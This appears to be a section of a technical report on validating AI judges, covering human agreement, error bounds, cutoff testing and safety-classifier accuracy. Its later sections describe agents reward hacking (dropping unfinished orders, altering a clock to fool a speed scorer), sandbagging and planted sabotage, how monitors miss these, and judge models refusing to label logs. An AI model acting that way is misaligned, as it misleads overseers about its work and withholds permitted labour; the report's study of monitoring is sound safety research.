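A judge can't be expected to agree with people much more than people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had two people label each of 90 responses for a specified violation. Its judge agreed with the individual annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between people. With so few responses, chance could shift the 86.7% by five to seven points in either direction.

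A judge's kappa with a person can be close to the kappa between two people even when the judge makes different distinctions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted models' replies to users who disputed a claim by whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, but where the two people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four groups into two, for keeping and dropping the claim, raised that match to 85.2% and the judge's kappa to 0.67.

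The comparison also has to be like for like. Researchers often compare the judge with a majority vote but compare people with each other one at a time. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with. If people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, two of them agree on 82% of items. A majority of three is right 97% of the time, so another person would agree with it on 88%. A judge exactly as accurate as one person would seem to beat people by six points. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), majority voting among three people raised their agreement with models by 0.08 on average. (The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters and ordered scales.)

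*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each person with the median of the others. The paper re-analysed three software-engineering benchmarks in which people had rated code summaries, commit messages (short notes describing a change to a program) and code readability. The best judge from each original study fell below this human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges.

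On the items that people disputed most, some judges still appeared to outperform people. He and colleagues showed that selecting items this way could produce the effect. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagreed, so the selection lowers the raters' measured agreement, while the judge had no part in it. On disputed code summaries, a held-out person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage in rating content. These ratings were on a graded scale, but the same problem would arise with yes/no labels.

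How judges compare with people depends on the task. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made a similar held-out comparison on two datasets. On PandaLM, which asks which of two responses is better, the best judge's kappa was 0.75 and people's was 0.92. On a set of technical answers with three possible grades, the best judge's was 0.62 and people's was 0.56.

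### Can the judge replace a person?

Two procedures turn this comparison into a statistical test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of them. This test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test works as follows:

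1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, and three human labels for each.
2. Measure the agreement among the three labels across the sample.
3. Replace one label per item with the model's label and measure the agreement again.
4. Repeat this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

If agreement among people is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, and agreement with the model included may fall to about 0.56.

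Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With the best of several prompts for each combination, they passed in 95, though picking the best prompt afterwards may account for some of the increase. Models that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100 as well. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the model to preserve.

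Passing the test means the model is an acceptable substitute for a typical annotator. The test doesn't measure the model's false-positive rate at any cutoff, so an operator who has to keep that rate below 1% needs a separate test.

### When competent people disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes, which discussion or a third opinion can settle. Others remain because the criterion allows more than one reading. There are three common ways to turn such disagreements into labels.

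A majority vote among annotators gives one label per output, which makes error rates easy to calculate. But it treats a 6–4 split the same as a unanimous vote, so a judge model that agrees with the four is counted as wrong even though its answer is defensible.

A developer can instead keep the split. If seven of ten people answer "yes", the output counts as 0.7 of a yes case and 0.3 of a no case. One way to compare the judge with the split is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

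Σ (share of people giving the answer) × log(share of people / judge's probability)

If 70% of labelers answer "yes" and 30% answer "no", the KL divergence between their answers and a judge's probabilities is 0.02 for a judge that gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and 0.78 for one that gives it 99%. A lower score means a closer match. Both judges would print "yes", so comparing their printed answers with the majority label couldn't distinguish them.

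The third option is to let people choose every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose ten people are asked whether a reply is toxic. Two accept only "yes", four accept only "no", and four accept either. If the last four had to choose one answer and split evenly, the count would be four "yes" and six "no", and the reply would pass as harmless. But six of the ten consider "yes" a reasonable answer, so an operator who wants to withhold anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should block the reply.

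*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of judge depends on whether raters give a single answer or every answer they consider reasonable. Models answered 11 rating tasks in both formats, and they differed in how they resolved doubtful cases when they had to choose one answer. In a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight judges by agreement with people's single answers, but first when every reasonable answer counted. Across all the tasks, judges selected by single answers performed up to 31% worse than those selected by all reasonable answers, according to the paper's final version.

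The datasets contained only people's single answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of values. The best method based on single answers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was nearly as good as theirs until that probability reached 20% to 30%. The 31% figure is therefore a worst case, but it shows that the risk is real when criteria are vague.

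The first recommendation is to add a "maybe" option to the question and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The operator can then decide whether "maybe" leads to blocking, release or review, instead of leaving that to each annotator. If adding the option is impossible, the recommendation is to have annotators select all reasonable answers. For a labelled set that already has single answers, collecting both a single answer and all reasonable answers for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

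### When there are no trusted labels

For some criteria, reliable answers are too expensive to get. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from its repeated verdicts on the same items. It uses a latent class model, which treats the true answer as an unobserved variable and finds the error rates that best explain the verdicts. This can work without human labels if the judge answers "yes" much more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no. The estimates are wrong if the judge's mistakes don't fit the statistical model's assumptions.

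Testing a judge by running it repeatedly has a serious limitation, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time looks just as consistent as one that is always right. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the errors of one Qwen3 judge had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated runs. When errors are this correlated, more runs add very little information, and even a small set of carefully checked labels is probably worth more.

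### Separate data for choosing and testing

A developer can't use the same labelled outputs both to choose a cutoff and to measure how well it works. If the developer meets a 1% cap on false alarms by setting the cutoff to flag exactly ten of 1,000 outputs labelled "no", the false-positive rate measured on those outputs is 1% however good or bad the judge is.

The true rate on new outputs depends on which 1,000 cases were in the set. If they were a random sample and no scores are tied, the true rate will average 11/1,001, or 1.1%, and exceed 1% in about 58% of such samples. The more cutoffs, prompts and judges a developer compares on the same data, the more luck will contribute to the best result.

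To test a cutoff on outputs that did not influence it, the developer divides the labelled outputs into three parts. The developer revises the classifier's prompt using the first part, chooses the cutoff using the second, and uses the third once, to measure the final system. All responses to the same user prompt should go in the same part, because otherwise the test will contain near-copies of outputs that influenced the choice. If the developer changes the cutoff after a disappointing result, the third part has influenced the cutoff too, and another test requires newly labelled outputs.

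### How many labels does a test need?

If a judge raises no false alarms on *n* no cases, its true rate could still be above zero. A judge with a false-positive rate of *p* would pass all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this probability must be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% requires 299 test cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. In general, zero errors in *n* cases gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate.

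If there are some false alarms, the exact binomial method, also called the Clopper–Pearson method, asks the same question. It finds the highest true rate that would still produce so few errors with a probability of at least 5%. Each false alarm increases the number of no cases needed:

| False alarms in the test | No cases needed to show a rate below 1% | No cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
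|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |

The developer should fix the number of cases before the test. Adding cases until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test on new data, 14 of about 100 safe prompts went unanswered. The exact two-sided 95% interval for that rate, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, runs from 8% to 22%, so the test couldn't show whether the cutoff met its 10% cap.

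Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple evaluations and 100 for complex conversations. These numbers are for evaluating target models and are low for testing a strict filter. If a filter raises no false alarms on 100 harmless conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still about 3%.

Measuring a true-positive rate of about 90% to within five points takes a separate sample of around 140 true yes cases. If yes cases are 1% of outputs, a developer would have to label about 14,000 random outputs to find that many. Labelling only the outputs that the judge flags would take less work, but the developer could then measure only precision, because the sample would leave out the yes cases that the judge missed.

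As a compromise, the developer can label a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and weight each label by one divided by its chance of selection. If the developer labels one in 1,000 low-scoring outputs and finds one harmful, that output counts as 1,000 misses in the estimate. A single label can therefore change the estimate greatly, and the interval has to reflect that. Both error rates also matter beyond the filter, since *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to adjust hypothesis tests of a target model's failure rate.

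### Testing cutoffs in a fixed order

The exact bound can also help choose the cutoff. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used it to decide when a judge is confident enough for its verdict to stand. The operator sets a maximum error rate and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The procedure then has four steps:

1. List the candidate cutoffs from strictest to most lenient before looking at the labels.
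2. At the first cutoff, count the verdicts that are confident enough to stand and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the exact upper limit on the error rate. If it is within the maximum, move to the next cutoff.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last cutoff that passed.

Here is an invented example with 500 labelled outputs, a maximum error rate of 10%, and a 10% chance of exceeding it:

| Cutoff on confidence | Verdicts that stand | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit (90% confidence) | Result |
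|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | 7.7% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 250 | 18 | 7.2% | 9.8% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 350 | 33 | 9.4% | 11.8% | Stop |

The procedure chooses 0.90. A developer who looked only at the observed error rates would have chosen 0.80.

Testing many cutoffs usually makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The fixed order avoids this because the procedure can end on a bad cutoff only if the strictest bad one passes first, which has a probability of at most 10%. The common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides that 10% among all the cutoffs. With 20 candidates, each would have to pass at 0.5%, so fewer verdicts would stand.

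The procedure has to start at a cutoff with enough data. If only 20 verdicts stand at the first cutoff, the upper limit is 10.9% even with no errors, so the procedure stops immediately. This example needs at least 22 verdicts.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) scans cutoffs in the same order but also covers outputs that can be partly right. One of its bounds adds √(log(2/δ) / 2*n*) to the observed error, where δ is the allowed probability of exceeding the maximum. For the third row of the table, this bound is 14.9%. The exact binomial bound is 9.8%, so it is the better choice for yes/no labels.

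### "Trust or Escalate"

Jung and colleagues applied the procedure to judges that choose the better of two texts. Mistral-7B judged each pair first, and the pair went to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 only if the previous model's confidence was too low. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system abstained. To estimate confidence, they prompted the judge several times with examples of different people's preferences and averaged the probabilities.

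In one experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, Jung and colleagues aimed for at least 90% agreement with the human majority. They set the cutoffs on 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with a confidence cutoff of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
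| GPT-4, with the lowest cutoff that met the target on the labelled set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, with cutoffs tested in a fixed order | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method missed the target in about half of runs, as expected of a cutoff that only just meets the target on the data used to choose it. The fixed-order method met the target in 90.8% of runs, consistent with its 90% guarantee, and judged almost as many pairs. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the target was 85%. The third method met it in 54.4% of runs and the fixed-order method in 91.0%.

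However, the system left 44% of the summary pairs unjudged, and these were probably closer calls than the rest. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of people chose the majority answer for the pairs the system skipped, compared with 90.2% for the pairs it judged. A benchmark that counted only the judged pairs would leave out many of the close calls, so people or another judge still have to judge the remaining pairs.

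### Abstention with yes/no verdicts

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, used similar bounds for judges that decide whether an answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. An unsure judge searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if it is still unsure. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers a Qwen3-14B judge could assess under different limits on the share of wrong verdicts:

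| Question set | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 64% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 56% | 81% |

A weak judge can thus meet a strict limit, but only by abstaining most of the time. On Natural Questions with a 20% limit, giving a Qwen3-8B judge web search raised the share of cases it could assess from 7% to 82%.

The average error rate stayed within the limit in every combination of judge, target model and dataset. This is weaker evidence than the success rates in "Trust or Escalate", because an average over 100 random splits can stay within the limit even if many individual splits exceed it. The proof also covers only a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues searched many pairs for the best one, so they report a stricter version with a Bonferroni correction.

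In the main experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The guarantee therefore limits how often the judge disagrees with Qwen2.5-7B, not how often the judge is wrong, and the statistical method cannot correct mistakes in the labels.

A limit on the overall error rate can be the wrong guarantee for a filter, because a judge that calls every output harmless meets it when harmful outputs are rare enough. Operators should set separate limits for false alarms and misses, or for the precision of each verdict. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial for the Python library MAPIE, requires a precision of at least 80% for "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% for "not hallucinated", and lets the judge abstain on at most 20% of answers.

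With simulated scores, a simple search chose a single cutoff of 0.40. Precision for "hallucinated" was 82.8% on the data used to choose the cutoff and 80.6% on new data, just above the minimum. The risk-controlled method had the judge abstain when the score was between 0.40 and 0.50. Its precision on new data was 87.3%, and it abstained on 8% of answers.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. It limits the average error over all the labelled sets that a developer might have drawn, instead of making a promise about the one actually drawn. For false alarms, the rule is to choose the lowest cutoff at which

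(false alarms in the labelled set + 1) / (number of no cases + 1) ≤ cap

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next harmless output as if it were a false alarm. The table compares this rule with two others, for 1,000 no cases and a cap of 1%:

| Rule | False alarms allowed | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the cap on the labelled set | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
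| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Exact bound with 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

Conformal risk control suits someone who sets many cutoffs and cares about the average result. The exact bound is better for an operator with one filter and a firm cap, although its higher cutoff will miss more harmful outputs.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies the method to a group of judges that compare responses. It has to combine their votes exactly the same way on the labelled set and on new data, or the labelled outputs would no longer be a fair sample of what the system does later.

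### The assumption behind every guarantee

All these methods assume that future outputs resemble the labelled set. Conformal risk control requires the labelled and future outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them would be equally likely. The exact bounds require slightly more, that all the outputs are independent draws from the same source. If the labelled set contains only blatant attacks, the guarantees don't extend to subtle ones. A later section covers how far accuracy falls on new kinds of output.

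The guarantees also apply to the whole mix of outputs, not to each part of it. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate overall could have a 10% rate on medical questions if they make up 5% of the traffic. If the error rate on a particular group matters, that group needs a separate test with its own labels.

Some violations of the assumption do little harm. Jung and colleagues set their cutoffs on responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on responses from others, and the cutoffs still met the target in more than 90% of runs. But all the responses came from the same site, so the users and their questions were similar.

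### When to retest

A new version of the judge needs a new test, even if it is better on average. Yang and colleagues compared successive judges on the same responses. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 62% with the 4-billion one. On PandaLM, the 32-billion model scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest model's 77.9%. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant change. Two equally accurate versions can also have different score scales, and the old cutoff would then produce a different balance of false positives and false negatives.

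The most efficient way to check whether an update has changed a judge's accuracy is to run the old and new versions on the same labelled outputs and apply McNemar's test, which looks at the outputs where only one version is right. If the versions were equally accurate, each would be right on about half of these. Suppose that among 1,000 outputs, only the old version is right on 30 and only the new one on 15. Accuracy has fallen by 1.5 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judges disagree with themselves from one run to the next, so it helps to run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change without any update.

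A change to the prompt calls for the same test, since it can alter both the verdicts and the scores, and so does a change to the program that reads the judge's answers. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program recorded an unreadable first answer as a vote for option A and didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the result was due to the judges.

A new target model may need new labels as well as a new test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' work that it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't generally be applied to another. It recommends correcting for judge errors only if the labelled set covers the new agent, and reporting a range of possible results otherwise.

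Changes in users or their requests are harder to notice, because the operator hasn't changed anything. A regular random sample of outputs can detect them. Suppose people label 300 harmless outputs a month and the false-positive rate should be 1%, which means three expected false alarms. An alert set at seven or more false alarms would go off by chance in about 3% of months, and it would catch a rise in the false-positive rate to 3% about 80% of the time.

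Repeated checks are also multiple tests, so the chance of a false alert grows with each one. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* therefore recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at them. These intervals are wider than an ordinary interval for the same amount of data.

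A cutoff can remain valid after some changes. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches for the same questions after about three months. The search results had changed substantially, but with the old cutoffs the average error rate stayed within the limit, and the share of answers assessed changed by no more than six percentage points. The questions, answers and judge were the same as before, so this tested only one of the things that can change in use.

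## How accurate are judges, and which mistakes do they make?

Judges with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. On Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark of about 1,400 items, Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 85%. Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%.

### Seven safety benchmarks, one question

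To build Safety-Flag, Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven published benchmarks, about half of them harmful. The items include users' prompts, online dialogue, statements about social groups and descriptions of actions. Hu gave every model the same choice for each item, to flag the content as unsafe (option A) or not to flag it (option B). A "positive" item is a harmful one. Hu kept each benchmark's own labels, so "unsafe" covers an immoral act in one benchmark and toxic language in another.

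| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
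| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B was barely more accurate than a judge that flags everything, which would score about 50%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same model trained further on a stronger model's written reasoning, reasons before it answers and flagged far fewer harmless items. A model of this size and design therefore doesn't have to flag nearly everything.

Part of each model's leaning came from the answer format. When Hu swapped the letters, so that B meant "flag", Llama's false-positive rate on the XSTest prompts fell from 97% to 33%. On the Ethics benchmark, the swap raised the share of harmless actions that OLMo flagged from 3% to 73%, and cut the share of immoral ones it missed from 80% to 2%. OLMo seems to answer B more often whatever it stands for, and Llama and Gemma seem to do the same with A. Rewording the instruction had less effect, and reversed the balance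 of errors in only one of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Most of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and most of the items aren't outputs of language models. BeaverTails, which pairs users' prompts with models' responses, is the closest to this report's subject. Five of the six general models in Hu's main comparison did worse on it than on the whole set. Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate overall, flagged 30% of the safe BeaverTails items and missed 18% of the unsafe ones.

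### Confidence and human review

The six general models were overconfident. Their confidence, taken from token probabilities, averaged 94%, but they were right 74% of the time. Hu measured expected calibration errors (ECE) from 12.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it labeled nearly everything harmful with high confidence.

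Temperature scaling lowered the ECE considerably. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, and on the other half the ECE fell to about 4% or 5% for five of the models and to 12% for Llama. Liu and colleagues had found much smaller improvements with guard models, but they took the temperature from a different dataset. Hu's test was easier because both halves came from the same seven benchmarks.

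In Hu's test of human review, removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident cut the average error rate from 26% to 15%. For Qwen2.5-32B, removing only 20% of the items nearly halved the error rate, to 7.3%. Llama's error rate was still 33% after half of its items were removed.

Token probabilities picked out likely errors better than stated confidence did for all six models, even though stated confidence was better calibrated. An operator with access to both could use token probabilities to decide which items people should review.

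### General models or guard models?

Hu also ran four guard models on the same items, leaving out the Ethics benchmark because guard models aren't meant to judge everyday morality. The table compares them with two general models on the remaining six benchmarks.

| Model | Type | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% | 88% |
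| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 20% | 9% | 86% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 16% | 23% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% | 80% |
| Average of six general models | General | 33% | 18% | 74% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% | 73% |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated. However, Llama-3.1-8B raises the general models' average false-alarm rate, and without it they flagged about 23% of harmless items. WildGuard did best overall, but both it and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, which may have helped them.

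The guard models miss harmful outputs partly because their policies don't cover them. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so the model missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. A guard model can apply its own policy correctly and still miss outputs that an operator with a broader policy would count as harmful.

The table also compares models at their default cutoffs. With a lower cutoff, Llama Guard 3 would flag more texts, including more unsafe ones, and its results might then look much like Qwen2.5-7B's. Chegini and colleagues compare models more fairly by fixing the false-positive rate at 1%. Their results suggest that specialised training can make up for smaller size, but doesn't always. When the models answered directly, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter safety judge caught more unsafe texts than QwQ-32B, a general model four times its size,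 but QwQ-32B detected hallucinations better than the specialised Lynx-8B.

The strongest general models may well be more accurate than any of these. To check the labels in Safety-Flag, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Their kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87, which on a balanced set means disagreeing with about eight and ten of the 150 labels. Some of those labels were probably wrong or debatable, because on the Aegis items the two models agreed with each other (kappa 0.91) much more than with the labels (0.68 and 0.61). But they could also have made the same mistakes. The check was small, and Hu doesn't separate false alarms from misses.

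A guard model is a sensible choice when its policy matches the operator's and it has to check every output at low cost. It's a poor choice for a criterion outside its training, such as whether a response states a dose, where a capable general model with a clear prompt is the better starting point. The evidence for preferring a frontier model on ordinary safety categories is weaker, because Hu didn't compare frontier models and guard models at the same false-positive rate.

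### Cheating or honest failure?

Developers also use judges to look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Agents often get undeserved scores through ordinary mistakes, so a useful judge has to tell these apart from cheating. Kezendirane (2026) built a small test of whether judges can do this in *Hacking or Just Failing?*.

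An agent had to check four customer orders against delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its submitted list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without any evidence. An honest agent that recorded the wrong quantities could get the same score as one that cheated. A program labeled each episode by replaying the agent's actions and checking whether it had used either trick.

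The agent, Llama 3.1 8B, was not told to cheat, but it cheated or tried to in 14 of 60 episodes and failed honestly in 35. Three models judged the episodes with a cutoff of 0.5. In the main comparison, they saw the task, the agent's final report, a full log of its actions and a list of the changes each action made. "Positive" means attempted cheating. One prompt defined cheating as the two known tricks, and the other as anything that raised the score without real progress.

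| Judge | Definition in the prompt | Cheating caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Two tricks | 2 of 14 | 4 of 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Effect on score | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two tricks | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
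| Program with two fixed rules | – | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the prompt made the 8B judge miss less cheating but raise more false alarms. Gemini was better at telling cheating from honest failure under both prompts. With the second prompt, its AUC for separating cheating from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the 8B judge. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing nine of ten episodes honestly while the 8B model completed two. But there were only 14 cheating episodes, so the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. The models also differ in ways other than capability, so capability may not explain the whole gap.

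Giving judges the list of changes didn't always help. Under the first prompt, the list raised the number of cheating episodes the 8B judge caught from 10 to 13, but it also raised the number of honest failures it flagged from 10 to 20. Under the second prompt, the list lowered Gemini's catches from 11 to 9 and its false alarms from 3 to 1.

The 8B judge's false alarms had little to do with inflated scores. In a second set of 288 episodes, with a smaller agent, it flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes under the first prompt. Nearly all of those failures had scores that understated the agent's real progress.

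Kezendirane also tested a trick that neither prompt mentioned. The agent raised its share of completed orders by adding orders from outside the task to its list and completing those. Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes under any prompt. Its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders, but it didn't treat them as manipulation, even when the prompt defined cheating by its effect on the score. With the action log and the first prompt, the 8B judge flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures. A developer who looked only at those verdicts would have thought the judge understood the trick, but every one of its explanations claimed that the agent had removed required orders, which hadn't happened.

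The two fixed rules outperformed every model on the tricks they were written for, but caught no instances of the new trick. Where a developer knows exactly what cheating looks like in a log, a program should check for it, leaving the model to check for everything else. The study covers only one artificial task and weak agents. Gemini also ran with minimal reasoning, so a stronger judge might recognise the new trick.

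### Auditing the logs of stronger agents

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT for testing judges on longer and more realistic work. It contains 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks, 2,690 of which people reviewed. METR's best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) at a 5% false-positive rate, about the most its staff could check. The judges missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real running time. The judge, o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers.

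In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt and suspect a different one would have avoided the refusals.

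The false alarms become a problem when a judge screens many logs. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the reward-hacking figure at about 98% and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If that ratio refers to the 5% false-positive rate, 3% to 4% of the logs contain misbehaviour. If only 0.1% did, the same judge would raise about 51 false alarms for each real case it caught.

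Hall and Thompson conclude that these judges aren't yet suitable where an operator has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such estimates have to be corrected using the judge's error rates. If 3% of logs contain reward hacking, a judge with a 98% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate will flag 7.8% of all logs, more than twice the true share.

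The high catch rates may also overstate how much judges would catch in practice. METR found its reward-hacking examples through odd scores, keyword searches and automated screening, followed by human review, so the test leaves out cheating that escaped all of these. Most of the sandbagging examples came from a model instructed to sabotage its task, and METR then edited mentions of those instructions out of the model's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that agents might be capable of subtler sabotage.

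*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a harder test, in which Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each audited every record twice. Across both audits, each model at least partly identified 17 of the 33 planted faults, as many as several human auditors found between them.

Cheaper judges' false-alarm rates vary a lot at a shared cutoff. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these judges on about 5,000 examples from six reward-hacking datasets. Each judge gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the cutoff was 50. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of clean examples, Llama 4 Maverick 6.4% and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano gave higher scores in general, so a higher cutoff would remove many of its false alarms, but it would still be the weakest of the six, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.96 for the best. The four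 strongest judges with complete results caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the cheating in agents' logs than in the other datasets, which are mostly shorter and simpler.

### Approving wrong answers

Many judges accept too many wrong answers when they check for correctness. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

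About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with those rates would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for one that always answered "valid". Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%).

Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19% of invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then lowered the cutoff for rejection to four "invalid" votes out of 14, which caught 31% of invalid comments while still accepting 95.5% of valid ones. Changing the cutoff can't help much when most of the judges overlook the same fault.

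Judges of mathematics also tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), eight judges accepted 93% of correct answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 51% of wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, cites another judge that accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones. The review also reports the opposite pattern in AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

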